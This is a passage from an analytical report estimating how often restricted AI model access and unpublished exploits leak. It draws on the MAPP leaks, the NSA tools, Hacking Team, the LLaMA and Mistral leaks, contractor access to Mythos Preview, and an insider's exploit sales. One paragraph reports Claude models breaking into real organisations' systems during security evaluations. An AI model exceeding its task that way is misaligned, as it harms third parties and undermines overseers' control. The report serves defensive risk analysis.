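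Auriemma said that Microsoft wrote this program in November 2011, using a data packet he had supplied, according to the timeline from SANS Internet Storm Center (2012). The program also contained the text "MSRC11678", a case number from Microsoft's security team. The Zero Day Initiative denied being the source, according to Computerwoche's *Microsoft blames security info-sharing program for attack code leak*. Microsoft conceded in *Proof-of-concept code available for MS12-020* (2012) that the code appeared to match what MAPP partners had received.

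In May 2012 Microsoft identified Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese security firm, as the source of the leak and removed it from the programme for breaking its non-disclosure agreement (Wee 2012, *MAPP Update*). Wee did not explain how the code got from DPTech to the public. The leak did little damage because the code came out after the patch and could only crash a machine, not take it over.

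The next suspected leak preceded a much more harmful attack. In early January 2021, hackers began breaking into Exchange, Microsoft's email server software, through flaws that Microsoft had not yet fixed. MAPP partners did not yet know about these flaws, so the first attackers must have learned of them some other way. SecurityWeek, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Microsoft sent proof-of-concept code to some partners on 23 February. A second wave of attacks is thought to have started on 28 February, using some tools that resembled this code. Microsoft had planned to release the fix on 9 March but brought it forward to 2 March.

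A Bloomberg report that TechCentral republished in April 2021 dates the notice slightly earlier, to around 18 February. It says the attackers compromised more than 60,000 email systems and Microsoft's inquiry focused on at least two Chinese companies. Four partners said they had given Microsoft detailed logs of their network activity.

ESET's *Number of APT groups exploiting the latest Exchange vulnerabilities grows* adds that more than ten hacking groups probably used the flaws, and that at least three of them likely had an exploit before Microsoft released the patch. When so many groups have the same zero-day at once, someone has probably been sharing it. The source could equally have been a MAPP partner or the hackers who started in January. Microsoft told Gizmodo that it had seen "no indications" of a leak from inside the company and that any guilty partner would face consequences, but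 it has never publicly named one.

The 2025 case concerns flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation. Microsoft notified partners of the flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, according to Satter's *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system*. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) traces the first attempts to exploit them to 7 July, the day before Microsoft released a fix. It attributes the attacks to two Chinese state groups and a third group, probably also based in China, that later used the flaws to spread ransomware. The security firm Check Point also saw its first attempt on 7 July, against a major Western government, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft pins on-prem SharePoint attacks on Chinese threat actors*.

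Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative concluded that the details leaked through MAPP. According to SC Media's *Microsoft SharePoint compromise pinned on potential leak*, he based this mainly on timing, because partners first hear of a flaw two weeks before the patch and the attacks began within those two weeks. This evidence is weaker than that from 2012, when the leaked program carried Microsoft's own case number. Someone else could have found the flaws independently. The details could also have leaked through support staff Microsoft used in China, a practice ProPublica had been investigating.

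Even if a partner leaked the flaws, the leak did not cause all of the harm. Attackers found a way around the 8 July patch, so they could have kept breaking into servers even without early notice. Microsoft declined to tell Satter the status of its investigation.

### How Microsoft changed the rules

After the Exchange attack, Microsoft considered moving some partners out of the top tier, sharing less with companies close to certain governments, and adding watermarks to its samples. A watermark is a small distinctive detail, and if each partner's copy has a different one, Microsoft can trace a leaked copy to the partner that leaked it. Microsoft had used watermarks before, though it is unclear whether the February 2021 samples had any.

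People familiar with the review thought Microsoft was unlikely to expel its Chinese partners. Partners both send Microsoft information about attacks and receive it. Chester Wisniewski of the security firm Sophos told Bloomberg that Microsoft uses the programme to its own advantage. Expelling a partner would also leave that partner's customers with worse protection.

Microsoft restricted Chinese partners in July 2025. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reports that the new limits cover firms in any country that requires them to report flaws to the government. These firms no longer get proof-of-concept code. Under the current rules, Microsoft sends them general information six hours before the monthly release. Partners without this duty can get guidance 24 hours ahead, or five days ahead if they are experienced. Every partner must disclose any obligation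 to report flaws to third parties, and none may sell attack tools. Microsoft's programme page lists Alibaba and Baidu as partners.

Cutting the notice from two weeks to six hours gives a dishonest partner one fifty-sixth as much time to misuse it, but also makes it less useful to honest partners. Van Horenbeeck wrote that before MAPP, security firms took hours to days after an update to release their protections, so six hours will often be too short for an honest partner to prepare them.

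### A leak rate from partner-years

Microsoft (2010) reported that the programme had 65 partners in July 2010. Bloomberg counted 81 in April 2021, and The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025) put the number at around 100 in August 2025, at least 19 of them Chinese. If there were 65 partners from the start and the number grew steadily between these dates, the programme had accumulated about 1,280 partner-years (one partner-year is one organisation in the programme for one year) by July 2025, when Microsoft tightened the rules.

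Three leaks in 1,280 partner-years is a rate of 0.0023 per partner per year, or about one leak per partner every 430 years. At that rate, 200 holders would have a 37% chance of at least one leak in a year. If only the 2012 leak was real, the rate is 0.0008 and the chance is 14%.

Three events are a small sample, so the count could easily have been much higher or lower by chance. The standard 95% interval for the expected number of leaks, given three observed, is 0.62 to 8.77. There would be only a 1 in 40 chance of seeing three or more leaks if the true expected number were 0.62, and the same chance of seeing three or fewer if it were 8.77. For 200 holders, the interval implies a yearly chance of a leak between 9% and 75%. If only the 2012 leak is counted, the range is 0.4% to 58%.

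The interval also assumes that somebody noticed every leak. The three known MAPP leaks came to light only because someone posted the code publicly or attacks began conspicuously early. If an intelligence service had received a notice from a partner and used it against two or three targets, the leak would probably have gone unnoticed. One former member told Bloomberg that governments may see the notices with some frequency, since many partners are presumed to have ties to their countries' security services. The count includes no such cases, although each would be a leak.

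The table shows how unnoticed leaks change the result.

| Assumption | Leaks per partner-year | Yearly chance of a leak, 50 holders | Yearly chance of a leak, 200 holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 2012 leak happened | 0.0008 | 4% | 14% |
| All three happened, and there were no others | 0.0023 | 11% | 37% |
| The three are half of all leaks | 0.0047 | 21% | 61% |
| The three are a tenth of all leaks | 0.023 | 69% | 99% |

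MAPP partners also have something worth leaking for only part of the year. If every partner received every notice two weeks before the patch, it would hold unpublished information for about 168 days a year, whereas a holder of a restricted AI model has access to it all year. Scaling the rate of 0.0023 up to a full year gives 0.0051, and a 64% chance of a leak for 200 holders. The true correction might be larger, because many partners got shorter notice and only some received the Exchange code. It might also be smaller, because a partner that intends to leak a secret needs only a few minutes to do so.

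Leak rates probably vary widely between partners. In all three cases suspicion fell on Chinese firms, which made up about ten of the 80 or so partners in 2021. If there were ten Chinese partners until 2021 and 19 by 2025, they account for roughly 190 partner-years. Three leaks would then be about one per 60 partner-years, compared with none in the other 1,100. Two of the three cases are unproved, and investigators may have looked hardest at the firms they already distrusted. Still, a legal duty to tell a government about flaws could plausibly raise the rate, and Microsoft's new rules are based on that duty rather than on a partner's nationality.

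The other partners had no leaks in 1,100 partner-years, but that record doesn't rule out a meaningful risk. A leak rate of 0.0027 per partner per year would still produce no leaks over that period about one time in twenty. At that rate, 200 such holders would have a 42% chance of at least one leak in a year.

For planning, a leak rate of 0.1% to 1% per organisation per year seems defensible. With 200 holders, that gives a yearly chance of at least one leak of 18% to 87%. The MAPP record can't narrow this range much further, but it makes it unrealistic to expect a yearly risk below 5% with 200 holders. Each holder would have to leak about nine times less often than the average MAPP partner did, even if every MAPP leak was detected.

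### When the owner loses its own exploits

A developer can also lose its secrets without sharing them with customers. On 13 August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers posted hacking tools from the NSA and offered to auction more. The tools attacked firewalls from Cisco, Fortinet and other makers, and Cisco confirmed that one used a flaw it had not known about. The newest files dated from 2013, so the NSA had probably lost them about three years before the loss became public.

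The group posted more over the next eight months, and on 14 April 2017 it published a collection of Windows exploits. One of them, EternalBlue, let an attacker take over a computer through Windows file sharing without its user doing anything. The NSA had reportedly used EternalBlue for more than five years. Microsoft had fixed the flaw a month earlier, reportedly because the NSA warned it, but many organisations had not installed the update.

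On 12 May, 28 days after publication, the WannaCry ransomware began using EternalBlue to spread by itself from machine to machine. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted at least a third of the National Health Service trusts in England. NotPetya, an even more destructive program, used the same exploit in June. Both programs spread despite the early warning and the timely patch.

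Nobody has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers got the tools or how many people at the NSA had access to them, so the case can't be used to calculate a leak rate. It does show that a leak can go unnoticed. Symantec's *Buckeye* (2019) found that a Chinese hacking group had used a version of some of the same tools by March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers published them. Symantec thought the group might have rebuilt them from traffic it captured during an NSA attack, in which case the NSA exposed part of its secret by using the tools.

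In July 2015, an intruder published about 400 gigabytes of emails, source code and exploits from Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold surveillance software to governments. Within about two days, criminals had added one of the exploits, for Adobe's Flash Player, to ready-made attack kits. Adobe released a fix on 8 July, three days after the publication, and fixed two more Flash flaws from the same files the following week.

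Hacking Team's arrangement with its customers partly resembled hosted access. A police force that wanted to infect a suspect's computer generally asked Hacking Team to prepare the bait and deliver the exploit from the company's own servers. This kept the exploits away from dozens of customers but did not protect against a break-in at the company. The intruder reported getting in through a flaw in a device on the edge of the company's network, then through poorly protected backups.

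### Exploits that stayed secret for years

These cases are all failures, so they show little about how often secrets last. The best evidence on that question is *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organisation RAND. They obtained data on more than 200 zero-day exploits, covering 2002 to 2016, from a private research group that they identify only by a code name, and checked whether anyone had since made each underlying flaw public.

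The exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years from the discovery of the flaw to its public disclosure. A quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Almost 40% of the flaws were still unknown to the public when the study ended. Ablon and Bogart also estimated that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7% of the flaws in a typical stockpile within a year.

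The two estimates come from different calculations and do not fit a single constant rate. At a constant rate, an average life of 6.9 years would mean that about 13% of exploits die each year. *Taking Stock* (2017), by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, found faster rediscovery, estimating that 15% to 20% of the flaws in its data had a second discoverer within a year. Its data came from flaws in popular open-source software and browsers that many people were examining at once, which probably explains much of the difference.

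A small, specialised group can evidently keep most of its exploits out of public view for a long time. If members of the group RAND studied had often sold or lost its exploits, attackers would probably have used them widely, defenders would have noticed, and few of the exploits would have lasted seven years. However, RAND did not set out to measure leaks, and a flaw can leak without becoming public. The sample may also make such groups look more secure than they are, since a group that had suffered an embarrassing theft would have had less reason to share its files with researchers.

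Even if nothing leaks, outsiders can find the same flaws independently. If a trusted access programme held 1,000 unrepaired flaws, outsiders would find and disclose about 57 of them in a year at RAND's rate, or more at the rate in *Taking Stock*. Both studies predate AI models that find flaws by the thousand. As more companies' models search the same code, rediscovery should speed up, and a stockpile should lose its secrecy sooner.

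### Restricted models that got out

Before Mythos, AI developers had tried restricted release with less dangerous models, often giving users copies of the weights. On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied and agreed to its terms. A week later, someone posted a public download link on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown notices to some websites hosting copies, but the files kept circulating, and within about a week of the leak hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops.

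Meta did not publish the number of researchers it had approved by then. At the MAPP rate of 0.0023 a year, it would take about 15,000 holders for a 50% chance of a leak within a week. Meta had probably approved far fewer in its first week, so LLaMA's holders almost certainly leaked at a higher rate than Microsoft's partners. They also had less reason to be careful. A security firm that leaks a MAPP notice risks its reputation and its place in the programme, while a student who posted LLaMA might have thought they were helping other researchers.

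A model from Mistral, a French AI company, also leaked. In late January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, and people who tried it noticed that its answers resembled Mistral's. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was an old Mistral model built on Meta's Llama 2 and blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer. The copy was watermarked and quantised, meaning that its weights were stored less precisely to make the files smaller. Mensch did not demand its removal. The loss mattered little because the company had better models by then.

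The public first learned of Mythos through a mistake at Anthropic. In late March 2026, about two weeks before the official announcement, Fortune reported that the company had left a draft blog post about the model in a public store of files. Anthropic blamed human error in setting up its publishing software and closed off the files. Nobody obtained the model or its weights this way, so it was not a leak in the strict sense. But outsiders learned that the model existed and was unusually good at hacking, which gave them a reason to look for a way in.

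### How closely these cases match hosted access

| Case | Who had the secret | Time until it got out | Route | Could the owner undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPP, 2012 | Roughly 65 to 80 firms | Three and a half years after the programme began | A partner broke its agreement | No, but a repair was already out |
| MAPP, 2021 and 2025 (suspected) | Some of about 80 firms, then of about 100 | Within two weeks of the first notice | Unproved | No, and repairs came after the attacks began |
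| NSA tools | Unknown number of staff and contractors | About three years from the newest files to publication | Unknown | No, though Microsoft repaired the Windows flaw first |
| Hacking Team | One company with a few dozen staff | About 12 years after its founding | Outside intruder | No, but Adobe repaired the Flash flaws within days |
| LLaMA | Approved researchers, number unpublished | One week | Someone shared a copy of the weights | No |
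| Mistral | Early-access customers, number unpublished | Months at most after the first customers got it | Customer's employee | No |
| Mythos draft | Anyone who found the files | Before the announcement | Developer's own mistake | Only partly, as the news was out |

The number of holders explains surprisingly little of the variation in time to a leak. LLaMA leaked in a week, while MAPP had no known leaks for over three years with about as many security firms as Glasswing had members in its first weeks, or somewhat more. How much the holders had to lose and how easily they could pass the secret on seem to have mattered at least as much as their number.

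The LLaMA and Mistral leaks are poor guides to how often hosted access leaks, because the holders of those models had the weights and could quickly copy them. Employees of Glasswing members don't have the weights, so they can't post them. Hacking Team and the NSA are better comparisons for theft of a hosted model's weights, because their secrets leaked from the owners themselves and the number of customers made no difference.

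MAPP is the best comparison for the unpublished flaws. Like a Glasswing member, a MAPP partner holds information that attackers can use until the flaws are patched and that nobody can take back. But Microsoft sends its partners only a few weeks' worth of flaws at a time and has usually finished the patches, while a Glasswing member may hold hundreds of unpatched flaws for months, so a single leak could expose far more.

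The MAPP rate is probably too low an estimate of how often access to the model itself would leak. A MAPP leak generally happens only when a partner chooses to break its agreement or is hacked, but a login can also leak through a reused password or a contractor's account, as the outsiders' access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 suggests.

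## Access through suppliers and subcontractors

The people who used Claude Mythos Preview without permission in April 2026 reportedly got in through a company that did contract work for Anthropic, and apparently not through a member of Project Glasswing. Anthropic had vetted about 50 organisations for that programme, but some of its own suppliers could also reach its models, and the published membership figures left them out.

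### The intrusion of April 2026

A handful of people in a private online forum started using Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (21 April 2026). Bloomberg had seen documents and spoken to one person, who asked for anonymity for fear of reprisal. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. The demonstration makes it hard to doubt that the group had access, but how it got in is less certain.

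The forum was a Discord channel whose members gather information about unreleased AI models. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group relied partly on this person's access. The group then guessed the model's online address from the regular pattern Anthropic uses for its models. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the guess drew on information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had stolen from Mercor, a training-data company.

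Knowing a model's address shouldn't be enough to use it, because the server also checks for a valid login or key. The contractor's existing access therefore probably worked for Mythos too, even though Anthropic had restricted the model. If so, the serious mistake was in the permissions, and a less predictable address would only have slowed the group down.

Bloomberg's source said the group had used Mythos regularly since the first day, though not for cybersecurity. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic's Mythos before CISA did* reports that the group used it to build simple websites. A member also claimed to have access to other unreleased Anthropic models, but Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* found no confirmation of this.

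On 22 April Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*. It had found no evidence that the activity went beyond its vendors or affected its own systems. That is limited reassurance, because the group behind the reported access wanted to use the model, and the vendor's environment was enough for that.

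Anthropic had revoked the access by 28 April, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from Cal-CSIC, California's state cybersecurity centre. The bulletin also cites public reports of three intruders, but it misdates the model's announcement, so that figure may be unreliable too.

### What Anthropic later confirmed

On 14 August Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks of its models between February and July, which ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarises. The report gives a fuller account of misuse by suppliers' workers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. After an outside tip in April, Anthropic found that a small number of workers at data-labelling vendors, which employ people to rate and correct AI models' answers, had used a flaw to get an API key. They used models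 outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, and this access remained open for several weeks.

This is probably the incident that Bloomberg reported, since the month and the model match and both accounts involve a vendor's workers. They differ in some details:

| | Press reports in April, mostly from an anonymous source | Anthropic's own account |
|---|---|---|
| Who used the model | A handful of people on Discord, one of them employed by a contractor | A few contractors at data-labelling vendors |
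| How they got in | The contractor's access and a guess at the model's address | A flaw that let them obtain an API key |
| How long it lasted | From 7 April until at least 21 April | The path was open for several weeks |
| What they did | Built simple websites | Used models outside their assigned work |
| Role of the Mercor data | Helped with the guess | Not part of the April statement |

Hackread also reported that the intruders exploited shared accounts and keys at vendors that carry out security testing. Anthropic had not named the vendor at that point. Mercor supplies training data, but the April reports do not link the contractor in the group to it. If Bloomberg and Anthropic described two separate incidents, people at Anthropic's suppliers accessed Mythos Preview without permission twice within weeks of its announcement.

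In April, Agnidipta Sarkar of the security firm ColorTokens credited Anthropic with detecting and containing the breach (Alger, 2026, *Security Leaders Discuss the Claude Mythos Breach*). If the outside tip was about the same incident, Anthropic contained it only after someone else had pointed it out.

Anthropic also disclosed in its August report that it had left its bioweapon filters off in 133 million chats with contractors. According to ai.rud.is, the gap lasted eleven months. Anthropic conceded that its previous risk report, from February, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", referring to the systems on which the contractors do their rating. That Anthropic calls the platforms "our" suggests that much of the fault was its own, although The Next Web had called the April intrusion a vendor's security failure as much as a failure to govern the model.

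### A theft three suppliers away

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. It told Fortune that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the March attack on LiteLLM (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) recorded Mercor on 1 April as the first victim to confirm a breach.

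According to the security firm Halborn, the malicious code in LiteLLM stole credentials for Mercor's systems, and the attackers used those credentials to get in and take data.

Lapsus$, an extortion group, claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to contain internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor confirmed the breach but did not answer Nolan's questions about these claims. Reports that the thieves had also taken information about customers' secret AI projects were unconfirmed when Nolan wrote. Even so, Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and two other customers, OpenAI and Anthropic, began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

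If the reports are right, a weakness in Trivy, the scanner through which the attackers had reached LiteLLM, helped outsiders find Mythos Preview a few weeks later. Anthropic used Mercor, Mercor used LiteLLM, and LiteLLM's developers used Trivy. Anthropic could have inspected Mercor's security, but it had little reason to examine a scanner used to build a free program that Mercor had installed. Nobody needed to take the model from Mercor, because someone who already had a way in could use information about where Anthropic puts its models.

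### How suppliers add to the number of holders

The list of partners was a poor guide to who could use Mythos. The reported route of the April leak didn't involve any of the thousands of people at Glasswing companies who could use the model, though David Lindner of Contrast Security blamed the leak on them. The contractor could probably have got in the same way if Anthropic had admitted no partners. Meanwhile, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect the country's critical systems, had no access, as Tech Brew pointed out.

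Any estimate of leak risk should include the developer's own suppliers. If 20 of them can reach a restricted model and each has a 1% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 18% before any partner has access. Adding 50 partners with the same individual risk raises it to 50.5%, compared with 39.5% for the partners alone.

Partners have suppliers as well. Suppose that each of n organisations lets m suppliers use the model, and that each supplier lets in m more. There are then n organisations, nm suppliers and nm² suppliers of suppliers, which makes the total number of holders:

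n(1 + m + m²)

For 50 organisations and m = 3, this comes to 50 + 150 + 450, or 650 holders. The developer has vetted 50 of them, about 8%. A programme with 200 organisations would have 2,600 holders. If the suppliers' suppliers each let in three more, the programme of 50 would grow to 2,000 holders.

The total depends heavily on m. Admitting 25 organisations instead of 50 would halve it to 325, while keeping all 50 and lowering m from 3 to 1 would reduce it to 150. To reach 150 by excluding partners, the developer could keep only 11 or 12 of them. A developer that wants fewer holders should therefore consider limiting access among its partners' suppliers before it turns defenders away.

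The value of 3 is only an illustration. It is difficult to estimate m from outside, because m counts only the suppliers that can use the model, and a company's full list of suppliers is much longer. A 2023 study of such lists by SecurityScorecard, a firm that rates companies' security, and the Cyentia Institute found that 98% of organisations dealt with at least one supplier that had suffered a breach in the previous two years. Half had indirect ties, through their suppliers, to at least 200 firms that had suffered a breach in that period. Hardly any of these firms would need a login to a restricted AI model, but a single employee at a partner could give them one.

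The formula also treats every supplier as a different company, so 650 is the maximum count for 50 organisations with m = 3. A consultancy that serves ten partners should count once, though a break-in there could expose ten accounts.

The leak rate from Microsoft's programme for sharing flaws with security firms, 0.0023 per partner per year, already covers partners' suppliers, because if a firm's subcontractor had leaked a notice, the leak would have counted against the firm. For 50 partners, the rate gives an 11% chance of a leak in a year. Applying it to all 650 holders would wrongly give 78%, because it would assign every supplier the same risk as a whole partner. The rate does not cover the developer's own suppliers, so a developer has to add those separately.

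### Who sits in the chain

The parties in a chain differ in what they can reach, and often the developer is not the one that checks them.

| Party | What it may be able to reach | Who usually vets it |
|---|---|---|
| Data and testing contractors | Models on the developer's rating or testing systems, sometimes before release | The developer vets the firm, and the firm vets its workers |
| Outside evaluators | Models with their safeguards reduced | The developer |
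| Cloud resellers | A customer's cloud account, sometimes with the power to add users | The cloud provider and the customer |
| Managed security firms | Their clients' networks and lists of flaws, and perhaps a client's login to the model | The client |
| Consultants at a partner | Much of what the partner's staff can reach | The partner |

Data contractors are the largest group in the supply chain. The lawsuit that followed the Mercor breach concerns more than 40,000 people, according to The Next Web. Most data contractors don't need a model that writes exploits, so a developer can usually deny them access without losing much.

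Evaluators are harder to keep out because they have to test the dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that security evaluators, and some partners with early access, work with models whose safeguards the company has reduced. Otherwise the safeguards would block the tests.

Anthropic knew little about what was happening in at least one evaluator's systems. In July 2026, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. The models were supposed to be working in a simulation, but a configuration error had left the simulation connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case, from January, which the company found only in August. The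 same evaluation partner had built all four tests.

The evaluator had permission to use the models, so these were failures of the models' behaviour rather than leaks. But an outsider who had got into the same environment could also have gone unnoticed for months. In the spring, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. It later admitted that this effort had missed "evaluations—and third-party evaluations above all". For most evaluations, it had only run automated reviews of a sample of the records afterwards.

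Cloud resellers and managed security firms matter most for small partners. A water company without a security department may pay one firm to run its cloud account and another to watch its network. Either firm could be able to create a login for the model. The developer would see a user at the water company and might not know that this person works for another firm.

Consultants raise a similar problem at large partners. A bank's consultants may work beside its own engineers and sign in through the same system. OpenAI forbids members of its programme to pass on their access, but a consultant with a username and laptop issued by the bank looks like an employee. The bank's administrator decides who gets a login, so the developer depends on that person to apply the rule.

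### How many breaches involve a third party

The largest regular count comes from Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries from October 2024 to November 2025. Almost a hundred contributors supplied the cases, including police forces, insurers and firms that investigate break-ins. A third party was involved in 48% of the breaches. Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* reports a share of 30% for the 2025 edition and 15% for the one before.

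Verizon defines third-party involvement broadly. TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* lists three kinds of case: attackers exploit a flaw in software the victim bought, steal the victim's data from a company that stores it, or reach the victim through a supplier connected to its systems, as happened to the American retailer Target. The April intrusion most resembles the Target case. Restricting suppliers' access would do little about flaws in purchased software, so 48% overestimates the share of breaches it could prevent.

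The share also varies by industry, from 32% in healthcare and 34% in finance to 61% in manufacturing. Verizon warns that differences in reporting rules and sample sizes can affect such comparisons.

SecurityScorecard (2025) found a lower overall share, with third parties involved in 35.5% of 1,000 breaches in 2024. It drew its cases from sources including news reports, lawsuits, company filings and criminal forums. The firm says it deliberately built a sample in which most breaches did not involve a third party, so the result partly reflects its choice of cases. In a separate study of the 100 largest US government contractors, it traced 58% of breaches to third parties. Those contractors may resemble the big companies in Glasswing more closely than the average victim does.

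These percentages give a rough idea of how much a developer could gain from controlling suppliers, but none of them is the probability that a supplier will leak. Suppose 200 organisations each have a 1% chance of a leak in a year, and 48% of leaks come through third parties. If the developer stopped all of those, each organisation's chance would fall to 0.52%, and the chance of at least one leak among the 200 would fall from 87% to 65%. The true gain would be smaller because of the flaws in purchased software.

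According to TechTarget, Verizon traced many of the breaches that start at suppliers to weak sign-in methods and to accounts with more privileges than they needed. Suppliers are also slow to fix these problems. Only 23% of the third parties that Verizon examined had fully fixed missing or badly configured multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password. Fixing half of the weak passwords and wrongly set permissions took almost eight months.

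### Controls on suppliers and the April route

A developer can write security rules into its contracts and require each supplier to impose them on its own suppliers. The Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* recommends such terms, along with multi-factor authentication and the removal of inactive accounts. Contracts can also require suppliers to report break-ins quickly. This would help because the third-party breaches that the security firm Black Kite studied in 2025 were disclosed after a median of 73 days, according to BriefGlance's *Third-Party Breach Report Reveals Growing Supply Chain Vulnerabilities*.

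But contract terms probably wouldn't have stopped the April intrusion. By Anthropic's account, the contractors were already going beyond their assigned work, so another clause forbidding it would have made little difference. Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security firm Acalvio, told Alger that "access controls are a policy, not an architecture, and policies fail". That is a fair description of a contract, but it seems too sweeping for access controls in general, since a server can refuse a login.

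Named users are a stronger control. Each person gets their own account, with a list of the models it can open, and signs in with a physical security key. An outsider can't use the account just by learning its password, and the developer can see whose account sent each request. Named accounts would have made shared logins of the kind Hackread described much harder to misuse. They would not necessarily have stopped the contractor, who was an employee with legitimate access and could have run requests for friends. In Anthropic's version of events, the workers obtained an API key, which works for whoever has it. Named accounts would have blocked this route only if Mythos had refused requests that came with an API key alone.

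A ban on subcontracting would reduce the number of holders the most. In the example, stopping partners from giving anyone else access would cut the number from 650 to 50. The ban would not have blocked the April route as Bloomberg described it, because the contractor's employer worked for Anthropic directly. It might have blocked the route in Anthropic's account if it had also barred the vendors from using outside workers, but data-labelling firms can hardly operate without them. A strict ban would also exclude hospitals and small utilities that pay other companies to run their security. A developer could instead allow only subcontractors it has vetted itself, which would keep the chain of access short without excluding these organisations.

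The most reliable barrier would have been a separate environment for Mythos, with its own accounts and keys, that suppliers' ordinary credentials could not open. Someone who guessed the model's address would then have been refused at login, and a key from a rating platform would not have worked there. Diana Kelley of Noma Security told Alger that the incident looked like "a boundary failure between trusted environments", which is the kind of failure that separation addresses. Separation would have worked under both Bloomberg's account and Anthropic's, provided that the contractor's firm was not assigned to work on Mythos. Anthropic said that the workers went outside their assigned work, which suggests that the firm had no such assignment.

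Separation creates more work for the developer, which has to maintain a second set of accounts and have staff approve each supplier that needs the model. It also can't keep everyone out, because outside evaluators need access to a model to test it. Anthropic now asks evaluators that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards to run security tests in a sealed environment, normally without internet access, and to keep API keys outside it. They also have to monitor each run and stop it if the model goes beyond its task. When Anthropic announced these rules at the end of August, it was still developing a companion set for partners with access to Mythos 5.

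## Insiders who take or sell what they are trusted with

Separate accounts and sealed environments keep unauthorized people away from a restricted model, but they do little to stop an insider, who has authorized access and uses it in ways the employer or developer forbids. Insider leaks are also harder to notice because the insider uses an approved account and device during normal working hours.

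### What an insider can do, and what record remains

An employee of a Glasswing company could lend an outsider a login or run the outsider's requests personally. The developer's servers can record the requests in both cases. A borrowed login may also show up as a sign-in from an unfamiliar device, but requests the employee runs from their own computer look like ordinary work. For example, a bank's engineer who asks for an exploit against a common web server might want to test the bank's own servers or might have a buyer, and the developer can't tell which from the request alone.

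Records of requests may not last long. Anthropic usually keeps data for no more than 30 days, so an employer that becomes suspicious in June may find nothing from March. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a newer arrangement that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. This keeps customers' secrets out of the developer's files, but investigators would probably have no old requests to review.

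An insider could also sell access. VPN Central's *Rumored Claude Oceanus Model Sparks Red-Team Leak Questions* discusses claims from June 2026 that someone had resold testers' access to an unreleased Anthropic model. Anthropic had not confirmed the claims.

If an employee steals exploits the model has written or unpublished flaws it has found, the developer won't see the theft, because the files are on the holder's computers. The holder may have a log of who opened or copied the files, but the log won't show who photographed the screen.

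Staff at the developer or a cloud provider could copy the weights. But the files are so large that moving them over a network should stand out from ordinary traffic, unless the person moving them can also delete the logs.

### A manager who sold exploits to a Russian broker

Peter Williams ran Trenchant, a unit of the defence contractor L3Harris that builds exploits for the US government and its allies. Over three years he stole eight exploits or parts of exploits and sold them to a Russian broker whose customers include the Russian government, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

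Williams would have looked like a very safe employee. He had worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's counterpart to the NSA, where he helped check the products that protect the country's classified networks. Such jobs normally require a high security clearance. He had then spent about six years at Trenchant and one of the firms that formed it before he first wrote to the broker, Operation Zero, in April 2022. Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* uses the court filings to reconstruct what followed.

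Trenchant kept its exploits on a network not connected to the internet. Williams had "super user" access, which let him see every tool and log on it, and he copied the code onto a portable device. He told the court that he had been depressed, burnt out and short of money. Prosecutors answered that he had earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant in those years and had spent over $718,000 on holidays. Money seems to have been his main motive on either account.

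In October 2024, 30 months after Williams first messaged the broker, the FBI warned Trenchant that some of its tools had reached a foreign dealer. Trenchant opened an inquiry and assigned Williams, its newly promoted general manager, to oversee it. The company later fired one of his subordinates, a developer. He says he worked only on iPhone exploits, but colleagues told him the company suspected him of stealing Chrome exploits.

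Williams was still selling in June 2025, when he signed a contract for an eighth item. He sent the code to the broker days before he met FBI agents to discuss the thefts. At that meeting he explained how an insider could get code off the closed network, and he later admitted that he had done this himself. By early August, 40 months after the first contact, the agents had a warrant to search his home.

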